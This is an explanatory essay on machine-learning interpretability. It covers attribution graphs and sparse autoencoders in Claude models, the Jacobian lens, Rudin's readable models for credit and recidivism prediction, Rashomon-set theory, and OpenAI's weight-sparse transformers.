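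Other failures come from the error terms, which contribute to the output but have no readable content. The team sent Haiku a request for password-stealing software, with the spelling and capitals scrambled, and Haiku refused. Almost every point in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so the team couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. This is a serious weakness because a substitute trained on ordinary text is least accurate on strange inputs, where people most need explanations.

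The graphs also show only active features, and sometimes the cause is an inactive one. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why Haiku invents facts about someone, researchers need to know why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits those features unless researchers think to add them.

Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well their graphs predict the effects of interventions in general. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. When they altered the activity of both the original model and the substitute, the changes one layer later were similar in direction (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical). The mismatch grew over later layers, and the predicted sizes of the effects could become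 wildly wrong, so the graphs are a good guide only to what happens near an intervention.

### Do the features belong to the model?

All of this assumes that the features are parts of the model and not just a convenient way for another network to divide up the model's activity. Several findings cast doubt on this assumption.

Features are often narrower than their labels. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a "say 'during'" feature that was active on all of them, but each feature was active on only some. The features also became more specific as the transcoder grew. A narrow feature can also replace a broader one in some cases, which leaves odd gaps in the broader one, such as a feature for American cities other than New York and Los Angeles. Researchers get around this by grouping features by hand, which takes a lot of work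 and probably loses information.

Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data also learn different features when they start from different random weights, as Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI reported in 2025. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B model, only about 30% of the features were shared between runs. The other features may still be accurate, since there can be more than one accurate way to divide a model into features. But a list of features can't be a unique inventory of what the model contains if most of it depends on the random starting weights. Barez and colleagues include this instability among the method's known failure modes, along with duplicated features and "dead" features that never become active.

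In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a more practical test. They tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts from a model's internal activations, including in kinds of prompt missing from the training examples. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a linear model that computes a score from the activations. The team compared ordinary probes with probes that used sparse-autoencoder features instead of raw activations. The ordinary probes were almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A probe that used a single feature did much worse. Probes that used about twenty features could fit the training examples, but they did clearly worse than the ordinary probes on unfamiliar prompts.

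The features could still be meaningful despite DeepMind's result. A probe can succeed by finding information in the activations that the model doesn't use, so a good probe may explain nothing about the model's behaviour. But if a sparse autoencoder had found the concepts the model uses, a few of them should have been enough to recognise a harmful request, and they should have worked well on new cases. The team moved much of its effort to other work.

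Researchers also disagree about whether these methods improve on single neurons. In Ameisen and colleagues' tests, transcoders did substantially better than neurons whose weak activations were set to zero, but Arora and colleagues later found that neurons did about as well as sparse autoencoders. It is still unclear which unit is best for describing a language model.

### Networks with a few hundred numbers

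Researchers lack a complete account of even some much smaller networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety and is unrelated to ARC Prize, set out to show this with *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The networks have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. According to a summary of *AlgZoo*, the largest one its makers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. By comparison, Claude 3.5 Haiku's substitute has 30 million features, each with many weights.

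ARC's researchers think the field has put too much work into partly understanding enormous models and too little into fully understanding slightly complicated ones. In *AlgZoo*, they argue that models with a few hundred parameters probably have to become easy to understand before anyone can fully understand one with billions.

ARC's standard is much higher than the one used here. The Dallas graph is useful although it leaves out nearly everything else in Haiku, just as a doctor can explain a fever without a complete account of the body. But ARC's result is evidence that size is not the only reason large models are hard to explain. The small networks have few parts and exactly defined tasks, and anyone can run every step by hand, yet most of them remain unexplained by ARC's standard.

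### Reading words the model hasn't written

In July 2026 Anthropic published a different approach, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The lens translates a model's internal activity into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to write, now or later. It doesn't require training a dictionary of millions of features.

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies this list by a fixed table of weights, W_U, to get a score for every token it could write next. In earlier layers the numbers aren't yet in a form that this table can read. The researchers therefore calculate how a tiny change in the stream at a given layer would change the stream at the end, for the current token and all later ones. They average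 these effects over a thousand texts to get one table, J, for each layer. For activity h, the scores are then

softmax(W_U · norm(J h)),

where "norm" rescales the numbers and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The averaging separates what the activity generally disposes the model to say from how one particular text happens to use it.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in its middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. To test whether the model was using it, the researchers replaced the "spider" part of the activity with the corresponding "ant" part and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step, this kind of swap produced the answer that fitted the new concept in 54% of cases for Claude Haiku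 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Swapping the middle concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the sequence of layers than swapping the answers directly, as one would expect if the model used the concept to work out the answer. The researchers made this comparison because the "ant" pattern might already contain a little of the number 6, in which case the swap would simply insert the answer.

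The lens reads only a small part of the model's activity. About 25 words are meaningfully active at a time, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in that activity. But this part has a disproportionate effect on the model's answers to questions like these. In a test on 90 questions, the researchers found a pattern for each middle concept without using the lens, then split it into a part the lens could read and a remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as predicted in 61% of cases. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers stopped the concept from re-entering the readable part in later layers.

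The most useful experiments for judging the lens are those where it would mislead a reader. The researchers gave the model passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the lens whatever the task. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" and asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they made the same swap and asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Someone who saw "Spanish" in the lens during the second task might well wrongly conclude that this was why the model wrote Spanish. A concept's absence from the lens also doesn't mean that the model isn't using the information. When a model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke them in about the right place even though no numbers appeared in the lens.

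Swaps also worked less well across a wider range of questions. The researchers asked four kinds of question about countries, months, animals and number words. The swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. It worked best for countries and badly for number words. One possible reason is that the lens has only one pattern for each token, while the model may represent a concept in some other way. The lens also produces a list without grammar, so a reader who sees "spider", "legs" and "eight" has to guess how they are related. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and even some later ones make no sense.

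### Descriptions in full sentences

Other methods are meant to avoid these limits by producing whole sentences about a model's activity. Researchers can copy the activity into a prompt that asks the model to describe it, train a model to answer questions about it, or train a natural-language autoencoder, which turns the activity into text and then tries to rebuild the activity from that text. *Verbalizable Representations* notes that such methods can express relationships that a list of words can't, but require far more resources and may produce descriptions with no basis in the activity.

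This risk is hard to remove because the tools that write the descriptions are good at writing plausible text. The natural-language autoencoder has a built-in check, since a description that left out something important would make the activity harder to rebuild. But a low reconstruction error shows only that the description carries the information, not that it is true. If the autoencoder wrote "the user is angry" whenever the input was in French, its second half could learn to interpret that sentence as French and rebuild the activity perfectly, while anyone reading the sentence would be misled.

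A better check is to put something known into the activity and see whether the description mentions it. The Anthropic researchers did this with the model's descriptions of itself. They told it that someone might have implanted a thought, then added the pattern for a word such as "lightning" to its activity. It reported the right word in most trials. In another test, they implanted nothing but started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought. Its most likely answer was "elephant", and the lens showed "elephant" in its activity while it read the prompt. The report was therefore right about the word but wrong about its origin. Checks like this measure how often a method recognises simple concepts that researchers have inserted. They don't show whether to believe a long description of a plan that nobody inserted, which is the kind of description people would most want to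 use.

### How much that adds up to

How much anyone can explain varies between deep learning systems, and the evidence allows only rough estimates. People can explain some networks with a few dozen parameters almost completely. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the best available estimate is that a quarter of prompts have a worthwhile partial explanation. The share of outputs explained in the stricter sense used here is probably lower. The researchers checked their graphs by intervening on the model, but they didn't use forward simulation to test whether someone who had read a graph could predict Haiku's answers to new prompts.

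In the larger Claude 4.5 models, researchers can often identify the unstated middle step in answering a short factual question and show that the answer depends on it. They can't yet predict which tasks depend on the part of the model's activity that they can read. No comparable work covers the most capable models of late 2026, and outsiders would need a model's weights to do it. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made attribution graphs available for popular models with public weights, so other people can at least test the method.

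So large models are still mostly unexplained at any level of detail that would let someone predict their behaviour in general, but these results don't show that they can't be explained. Some of the obstacles, such as the missing account of attention, are limits of the current tools, and other researchers avoid part of the problem by training models with few connections from the start. Barez and colleagues say it isn't clear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures that ordinary testing misses.

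Someone judging a model's research plan would get little help from any of this today. An attribution graph explains one token, so a plan of a thousand tokens would need a thousand graphs. If the success rate for short prompts carried over, about 750 of the graphs would give no satisfying insight, and someone would still have to work out how the other 250 fit together.

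## Does explainability cost accuracy on ordinary prediction problems?

Courts, banks and hospitals make many predictions from tables in which each row describes a person and each column holds a fact, such as age or number of past arrests. The answer is often yes or no. Rudin, who wants high-stakes decisions to use models that are readable by design, argues that on such problems a model small enough to read in full will usually predict as well as a black box.

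### Rudin's case

Part of her objection to post-hoc explanation is logical. If an explanation matched a black box in every case, it could replace the black box, so an explanation that can't replace it must be wrong somewhere. In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) reply that an explanation can leave things out without being false, especially if it draws on the network's internals instead of imitating its outputs. The Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku supports their reply, because it omits most of the model but correctly predicted the effects of interventions.

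Rudin's practical objections are harder to answer. COMPAS, a program courts use to score defendants' risk, needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If clerks mistype 1% of them at random, nearly three-quarters of the forms will contain an error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but a judge who can't see the model may not know they need to.

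Her alternative is a list of three rules. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A program called CORELS found these rules by minimising

share of training cases wrong + λ × number of rules.

The number λ sets how much accuracy a new rule must add to be included. At λ = 0.005, a rule must produce at least five more correct predictions per thousand cases.

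*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) compares CORELS, which produces readable rule lists, with COMPAS on ten test sets. CORELS was right 66.5% of the time on average and COMPAS 66.0%, but each method's accuracy varied by almost two percentage points between test sets. Both methods wrongly predicted arrest much more often for black people than for white people.

This comparison provides little evidence about deep learning, because COMPAS doesn't use it. Experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin herself thinks, based on its documentation, that people could probably understand the model if the company published it. The result shows that courts gained no measurable accuracy from a secret program with 130 inputs.

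A 2018 competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company, is a better test. Entrants had to predict from credit histories who would default on a loan. According to Rudin, the organisers assumed that no readable model could be accurate enough, so they told entrants to build a black box and explain it afterwards. Her team submitted a readable model and won a prize. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) describes their entry, an additive model that gives each fact about a borrower a score and combines the scores into an estimate of risk. The data had 23 columns, each with a meaning a person could understand. About half the borrowers had defaulted, so random guessing would be right about half the time.

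Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report how seven kinds of model did on these data, averaged over ten test sets:

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two-layer additive model (readable) | 73.8% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Support vector machine, curved boundary | 72.7% |
| Boosted decision trees | 72.3% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
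| Support vector machine, straight boundary | 72.0% |
| Random forest (many trees voting) | 69.7% |

Each figure is uncertain by two or three points, so the additive model's first place means little. But the deep network has no visible advantage, contrary to what DARPA's chart suggests. An even simpler additive model with one layer reached 73.6%, according to *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021). Rudin and colleagues also used a program that took 8.1 seconds to find a decision tree with only seven endpoints that was right about 72% of the time.

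Many people doubted that small models could be this accurate, and Rudin blames the older methods for building them. Those methods added one condition at a time and never went back to look for the best combination, so a tree might use 200 conditions where five would do. Finding the best small model is a very hard computational problem, and she admits it takes more computing, expertise and effort than training a black box.

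### When two models are equally accurate

Suppose a model gets 68% of 2,000 test cases right. The standard error, which measures how much this figure would vary by chance from one test set to another, is

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0104,

or about one percentage point. The model's true accuracy could easily be 66% or 70%.

Testing two models on the same people gives a sharper comparison, because only the cases where they disagree matter. Suppose they disagree on 400 of the 2,000. Since the answer is yes or no, exactly one of them is right each time. If model A is right on 210 of these cases and model B on 190, A is one percentage point more accurate overall, but two equally good models would often differ by that much by chance. A two-point gap, 220 to 180, would turn up about one time in twenty. So models that disagree this often can't be told apart if their scores are within a point or so,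 and a two-point gap is borderline.

The conclusion depends on how often A and B disagree. If they differed on only 40 cases, and A was right on 30 of them and B on the other 10, A's lead would still be one point, but it would be hard to attribute to chance.

A difference in accuracy can also matter when it is too small for a study to detect. A lender would make 10,000 more mistakes on a million applications for each percentage point of accuracy lost, and a test on 2,000 people might not detect a loss of that size. A finding of "no significant difference" is a good reason to prefer the readable model when someone has to defend each decision, but it doesn't prove that the two models are equally accurate.

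### Why there might be a simple model to find

Rudin explains these near-ties with the Rashomon effect. The statistician Leo Breiman named it after a Japanese film in which four people give different accounts of the same murder. In the same way, many different models can fit the same data almost equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model f in some family for which

L(f) ≤ L(best) + θ,

where L is the share of training cases a model gets wrong and θ is the extra error someone is willing to accept. If the best model is wrong 32% of the time and θ is 0.01, the set includes every model that is wrong at most 33% of the time.

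These models may work in very different ways. On the FICO data, Rudin and colleagues scrambled one column at a time to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling an external risk estimate raised the boosted trees' loss by 18%, but the additive model's by only 1%. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the boosted trees could therefore mislead people about why borrowers default, since the additive model predicts just as well while hardly using that column.

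Rudin argues that a large enough Rashomon set probably includes a model people can understand. This is plausible when outcomes are uncertain. In an invented example, a complicated model and a simple one disagree about a tenth of loan applicants, and for each of these applicants the likelier outcome has a 55% chance. Even if the complicated model always picks the likelier outcome, it is correct for 55% of them and the simple model for 45%, so the simple model is only one percentage point less accurate overall. Clearly written digits don't have this uncertainty. If the complicated model reads them all correctly, the simple model is wrong whenever the two disagree, so disagreeing on a tenth of the digits makes it ten points less accurate.

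Rudin and colleagues make the general argument by counting. They assume that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ. Suppose the Rashomon set, the set of models nearly as accurate as the best one, has room for four non-overlapping balls of radius δ. Each ball contains every model within δ of its centre, so it must include a simple one. At least four simple models are therefore nearly as accurate as the best one.

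The counting is sound if the assumption is true. Rudin and colleagues defend the assumption for decision trees by noting that a single deeper tree can reproduce any set of boosted trees, and that shallow trees can approximate deeper ones. However, the deeper tree may be far too large to read, and a shallow one is not guaranteed to approximate it closely enough on a particular dataset.

The argument also needs the Rashomon set to be large. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, try to explain why it often is. They start from noise in the outcomes, such as whether a released prisoner happens to find a job. In their simplest version, noise flips each label with probability ρ. A model that was wrong with probability p is then wrong with probability

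e = p(1 − 2ρ) + ρ.

With p = 10% and ρ = 20%, the error rate becomes 26%. The variance of the model's errors, e(1 − e), more than doubles, from 0.09 to about 0.19. Semenova and colleagues prove that this kind of noise always increases the variance.

They next prove an upper limit on how much worse a good model can do on new cases than on its training cases. The main term of this limit is

σ √(2 ln(|R| / ε) / n),

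where σ² is the largest variance among the good models, |R| is the number of good models, n is the number of training cases and ε is the chance that the limit fails. Noise raises σ and with it the limit. That alone doesn't prove that models do worse on new cases, since a limit can rise without the gap beneath it growing. But when the researchers added noise to four real datasets, the gap did grow.

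An analyst who notices this gap will usually switch to a simpler family of models, such as shallower trees. Semenova and colleagues simulated that choice and found that the best depth fell as noise increased. Within a simpler family, a larger share of models are nearly as good as the family's best, because making a family more complicated adds bad models much faster than good ones. The researchers proved this for decision trees under certain assumptions and showed it on 19 datasets.

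None of these steps proves that a person could read one of the good models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) shows that a large Rashomon set guarantees simpler accurate models only "under suitable assumptions", and hypothesizes that such sets explain why so many algorithms perform about equally well. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) reduces the requirements to two, which are enough noise to produce many good models and simple functions that can approximate complicated ones well enough. A new problem may not meet both, and the practical way to find out is to fit the best small model possible and compare it with the best large one.

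### Results from more tables

Rudin has worked on recidivism and credit for years, so results from a broader selection of problems matter. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* summarises a comparison on nearly 100 datasets and reports that a readable model could replace a black box on almost 70% of them without any loss of accuracy.

The study behind this article gives nearly the opposite figure. It compared readable models (small trees, rule sets and linear models with at most seven elements each) with black boxes (neural networks, random forests and other large models). The best black box beat the best readable model on 68.89% of the 90 datasets. Using the readable model lost little accuracy on most datasets and a great deal on a few, while on a few others it did much better than the black box. INSEAD's statement is defensible only if small losses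 count as none. The study may have favoured the black boxes a little, because it chose the best model on each side by test score and had more black boxes to choose from.

This is the best evidence here on how often readable models are less accurate, and it doesn't support the claim that there is no trade-off. The loss is usually small, but it may not be on a new dataset. How much loss is acceptable is also a matter of judgement. *Human knowledge models* compares models that use only four columns with much larger ones on four datasets. The small models beat the large ones on two datasets, but on another they scored about 5% below XGBoost, a program for building boosted trees. The paper calls this difference negligible in practice, but it might matter to a patient whose disease the model missed.

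Agarwal, a researcher at the University of Waterloo, proves in a formal framework that for any simple classifier there is a more complex one that is both fairer and more accurate. The improvement could be far too small to measure, so this result is compatible with all the ties above.

Researchers can also improve a readable model without making it bigger. In *NeuroRule*, Kodavanti, Shahrzad and Miikkulainen (2026) trained small neural networks on three medical datasets, then searched for short sets of rules that gave the same answers as the networks. The rules sometimes predicted better than the network, particularly for patients with unusual measurements. The researchers think this happens because the network's answers are more regular than the original labels, so the rules pick up general patterns instead of noise. Rudin's worry about imitations applies only when people keep using the black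 box. Here the rules replace the network, so they faithfully describe every decision.

A readable model can also be used for only some of the cases. In *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (2026), a readable tree can pass a case to a black box, such as a forest of 100 trees. If the readable tree handled 70% of loan applications, the lender could fully explain those decisions and would know which decisions it couldn't explain.

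### Whether people understand the small models

The accuracy comparisons so far assume that small models are easier to understand. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) tested this assumption with people in *It's Just Not That Simple*. They trained models to predict which Portuguese students were at risk of failing and the value of houses in King County, Washington. Participants saw the profile of a student or a house and guessed what the model would predict. In a second task, they saw the prediction and tried to name the input feature that had contributed most to it.

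People did no worse with black boxes than with readable models. The differences were not statistically significant, and the best scores on both tasks came from people using a black box, with or without SHAP, a post-hoc method that splits a prediction into contributions from each column. Readable models didn't do better partly because people misread them. Despite detailed instructions, people shown a decision tree often named the column at the top as the most important even when it wasn't. Extra information about a model helped only when it didn't confuse people.

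Guessing a model's output is forward simulation, so this result bears directly on whether the models are explainable. But people can often guess a prediction without knowing anything about the model. For example, someone might expect a model to flag a student with poor grades because such students often fail. Bell and colleagues distinguish between understanding what a model does and understanding how it works. Their experiment also had 160 observations in each group, so it could have missed a modest difference.

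The result supports Jacovi and Goldberg's demand that models described as readable be tested. Still, a short rule list gives anyone who reads it correctly a faithful account of how it makes predictions, which a black box does not.

### Pictures, sound and language

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables, where deep learning is least useful. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, note that boosted trees generally outperform deep networks on tables. They also explain why tables suit models that treat each column separately. Swapping two columns of a table loses no information, but rearranging the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence destroys most of its meaning. A column such as "missed payments" also has a meaning on its own, unlike the brightness of a single pixel.

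Rudin accepts that deep learning has a large advantage in image recognition, but argues that if a black box can find a useful pattern, a readable model might be able to find it too. Crook and colleagues think the history of the field counts against this. For decades, researchers tried to recognise images and process language with features they had designed by hand, and their systems did much worse than later networks that learned their own features. People recognise faces and understand sentences easily, but they can't write down how they do it in terms of pixels or words. This is good reason to doubt that researchers will find a readable model for these tasks, as they did with the seven-endpoint credit tree, though it doesn't prove that none exists.

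The other option is to keep the deep network and make part of it readable. A neural additive model does this by giving each input its own small network and adding up the results:

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

Each network fᵢ may be complicated inside, but it has only one input, so its whole behaviour can be plotted on a graph. A reader can take age's contribution from one curve and income's from another, then add them to get exactly the model's score. The curves are therefore a faithful explanation that people can use to predict new cases.

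The drawback, as Seet and colleagues point out, is that an additive model can't represent interactions between inputs. Suppose a high dose of a drug is right for heavy patients and a low dose for light ones, and a mismatch is dangerous. An additive model scores dose and weight separately, then adds the two scores. The two safe combinations together use the same four scores as the two dangerous ones, so both pairs have the same combined total. No cut-off can therefore have both dangerous combinations above it and both safe ones below.

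Adding a term for a pair of inputs would solve the dose problem, and people could still read the term as a grid. But a table with 23 columns has 253 pairs of columns and 1,771 groups of three. A 200 by 200 pixel image has about 800 million pairs of pixels, few of which would mean anything alone. Language also depends on interactions. "Bad" is negative and "not" usually is too, but "not bad" is mild praise.

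Prototype networks keep much more of deep learning's power. Rudin describes one that identifies birds. An ordinary deep network processes the picture, and a final layer compares parts of it with prototypes. Each prototype is a part of a training picture that the network picked out, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. To score each species, the network multiplies each similarity by a weight and adds up the results. For example, a similarity of 0.9 to the sparrow's head, with a weight of 2, adds 1.8 to the sparrow's score. The user sees the matching parts side by side, and these comparisons determined the answer.

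Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from, though she gives no figures and says they are harder to train. The similarity score remains unexplained. The network may rate two heads as 0.9 similar because of their stripes, their colour or the blurred leaves behind them, and the layers that compute the score are as opaque as before. A person can check how the scores are added but can't reliably predict the scores for the next bird. Such networks improve on saliency maps because they show what each part was compared with, but they explain only the last step of the prediction.

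In some fields, researchers can make more of a system readable once they know what to look for. INFORMS's *Amazing Things Come from Having Many Good Models* (2026), an account of a talk by Rudin, describes a black box that predicted breast cancer from mammograms years in advance. Her team found that it relied heavily on differences between the left and right breasts, which nobody had recognised as a warning sign. They then built a much simpler model around that comparison that performed nearly as well. This supports her view that readable models can work on images, but the team found the pattern by studying a black box. Rudin allows for this use of black boxes in research, though the example makes post-hoc explanation look more valuable than her argument suggests.

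Brain–machine interfaces, which turn brain activity into movements of a computer cursor or robotic arm, show a similar compromise. An older method, the Kalman filter, predicts the next movement from the last one and then corrects the prediction with the latest brain signals:

estimate = prediction + K × (signal − expected signal).

K sets how much weight the filter gives the brain signal. If the filter predicts a speed of 10, the signal indicates 14 and K is 0.25, the estimate is 11. Deep networks have generally decoded movements more accurately, but their users can't see this kind of calculation. *Exploring the Trade-Off Between Deep-Learning and Explainable Models for Brain-Machine Interfaces* (Cubillos et al., 2024) studied KalmanNet, which keeps the filter's equation but computes K with a neural network. An engineer can see how much each movement depended on the brain signal, but not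 why the network gave the signal that weight.

Cubillos et al. think this points towards decoders that are both accurate and explainable, but they still describe a trade-off. The Kalman equation makes KalmanNet easier to explain, but it also limits performance when the signals contain a kind of noise that was absent from training. KalmanNet also generalises to new conditions as poorly as other deep-learning decoders do.

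## Can a language model be made readable by removing most of its connections?

Neural additive models and prototype networks are partly readable because their designers restrict how the models combine inputs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried a restriction better suited to language. They trained small language models in nearly the usual way, but forced almost all the weights to be zero. A zero weight multiplies its input by zero, so it is equivalent to a missing connection.

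### Training with few connections

The restriction discourages superposition because spreading a concept out uses more connections. Suppose a model spreads the concept "inside a quotation" over 100 of the numbers in its residual stream, which researchers call channels, and ten later neurons use the concept. Each neuron needs 100 connections to read it, so together they need 1,000. If the model keeps the concept in one channel, they need only ten. An ordinary network has all its connections anyway, so it gains little from using one channel, but a network with few connections needs the ones this frees up. Gao and colleagues limited the number of nonzero weights, not the size of the network, so they could also widen the model and give it more channels in which to keep concepts apart.

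After each training step, a program keeps the weights furthest from zero in each table of weights and sets the rest to zero, removing those connections. If a table can keep two weights, 0.8, −0.5, 0.1 and 0.02 become 0.8, −0.5, 0 and 0. The next step can still change the zeros, but a removed connection returns only if that single step moves its weight far enough from zero to be among those kept. Training starts with all the connections, and the program removes them gradually, usually over the first half of the run. The sparsest models keep about one weight in 1,000.

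The models learned from Python programs that larger OpenAI models had written. The researchers also gave them a full table of how often one token follows another, so that the models wouldn't use their few connections to memorise common pairs. People can read such a table without special tools.

### From a model to a circuit

To measure how readable the models were, the team wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of Python. In one, the model chooses which quotation mark closes a string. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string to choose between ".add" and "+=".

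For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it alone. They divided the model into very small pieces, such as single neurons and the points where a layer reads or writes one channel. An automatic search then decided which pieces to keep by minimising

task loss + c × number of pieces kept,

where c sets how strongly the search favours small circuits. The search deletes a piece by freezing its activation at its average over the training data, so that it no longer responds to the input. The team usually accepted the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which a model can reach by giving the correct answer a probability of about 86% every time.

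Their main measure of explainability is the number of connections in these circuits, averaged over the 20 tasks. This number is easy to compute, but a small circuit could still be hard to understand, so the researchers also worked through three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose these three because the circuits looked simple.

### Closing a quotation

A Python string can open with a single or double quotation mark, but it must close with the same kind. The circuit for matching the marks has 12 pieces and nine connections, and the team drew all of them.

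The circuit relies on an attention head, one of the units that make up an attention layer. Each earlier token has a key and a value, and the current token has a query. In this circuit each of these is a single number, so token i receives the share of attention

exp(q × kᵢ) / Σ exp(q × kⱼ),

where q is the query and k is a key. The head adds up the tokens' values in these proportions.

Two neurons near the start of the model respond to the opening quotation mark. One detects quotes and is positive for either kind of mark. The other classifies the mark and is positive for a double one and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. The query is always positive at the end of the string, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

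Suppose the query is 6, and the key is 1 for the opening mark and 0 for each of 20 other tokens (these numbers are invented). The opening mark then receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 20), or about 95%, of the attention. If its value is +1 for a double mark and −1 for a single one, the head outputs +0.95 or −0.95. A positive output makes a double closing mark more likely, and a negative one makes a single closing mark more likely.

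This explanation is much more complete than the Dallas graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku. It covers every string of this type instead of one prompt, and it includes the attention step that Anthropic's graphs left out. But it doesn't cover everything these components do. Together, the two neurons and the head's key and value have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this circuit uses only nine.

### Counting brackets

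A flat list such as [1, 2, 3] ends with one bracket, while a nested list such as [[1, 2], [3, 4]] ends with two. To choose the right number, the second circuit estimates how deeply the list is nested. Each opening bracket activates a detector. An attention head that gives every token nearly equal weight then averages the detector's output over the text so far. A second head compares the average with a threshold, and the model writes two closing brackets only if the average is high enough.

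An average is an unreliable substitute for a count of opening brackets. Suppose each opening bracket contributes 1, every other token contributes 0, and the threshold is 0.15. A ten-token flat list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1, and a ten-token nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model classifies both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens without another opening bracket, its average falls to 0.1 and the model classifies it as flat. Adding a two-token comment with a stray opening bracket to the flat list raises its average to 2/12, or about 0.17, so the model classifies it as nested.

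Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, then produced them. The unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and the failures closely followed the strength of the channel that stores the average. An explanation should help researchers find problems like this one, which ordinary testing could easily have missed.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. They may use the same averaging method. If so, studying a sparse model taught the researchers something about ordinary ones. But small models can do badly on long inputs for many reasons, and the researchers didn't trace the failure inside the dense models.

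The published bracket circuit, which has seven pieces and four connections, is also tidier than the model because the team removed some components that seemed redundant and strengthened two others to compensate. They are "reasonably confident" in this explanation and "confident" in the one for quotation marks. In the third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, they found a plausible two-step method but couldn't completely separate it from the rest of the model.

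### What the extra readability costs

Across the 20 tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing more connections from a sparse model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its text prediction worse. Making the model larger without adding connections improved both measures. A larger model has more ways to arrange the same number of connections, and there are fewer connections per neuron to interpret.

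So at a given size, making a model sparser makes it more explainable but less useful, while making it larger improves the trade-off between the two. However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. If a dense model cost $1 million to train, a sparse model of similar ability would cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

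Better software could reduce this, but part of the problem is hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large, regular blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for such blocks can do about 989 trillion operations a second, while the rest of the chip can do only about 60 trillion. A sparse model's few connections are scattered irregularly, so it can't use the fast circuits well. A chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to bring together numbers from arbitrary places, and Gao and colleagues conclude that it could never match the efficiency of dense hardware. Training also wastes computation, because the program must calculate a possible change for every zero weight in case that connection returns.

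The team also found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models of the day. A team member writes in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a downside the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

### Whether the circuits belong to the model

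A small circuit may perform a task differently from the way the whole model does. *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. It mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, although the advantage was weaker for one of the three tasks. It also found several reasons to distrust the circuits.

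In the most worrying test, he searched for a circuit that did an absurd task. After a sentence such as "when rita went to the woods", it had to write "when" if the name was female and "is" if it was male. A circuit of about 30 pieces did this more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about ten pieces.

A reply to Drori's post suggests how this can happen. Suppose one piece of a model adds 3 to the score for "when" and another subtracts 3, so they cancel out in the complete model. If the search deletes only the second piece, the model starts writing "when". Choosing which pieces to delete is therefore a kind of training, and it can create behaviour that the original model never had.

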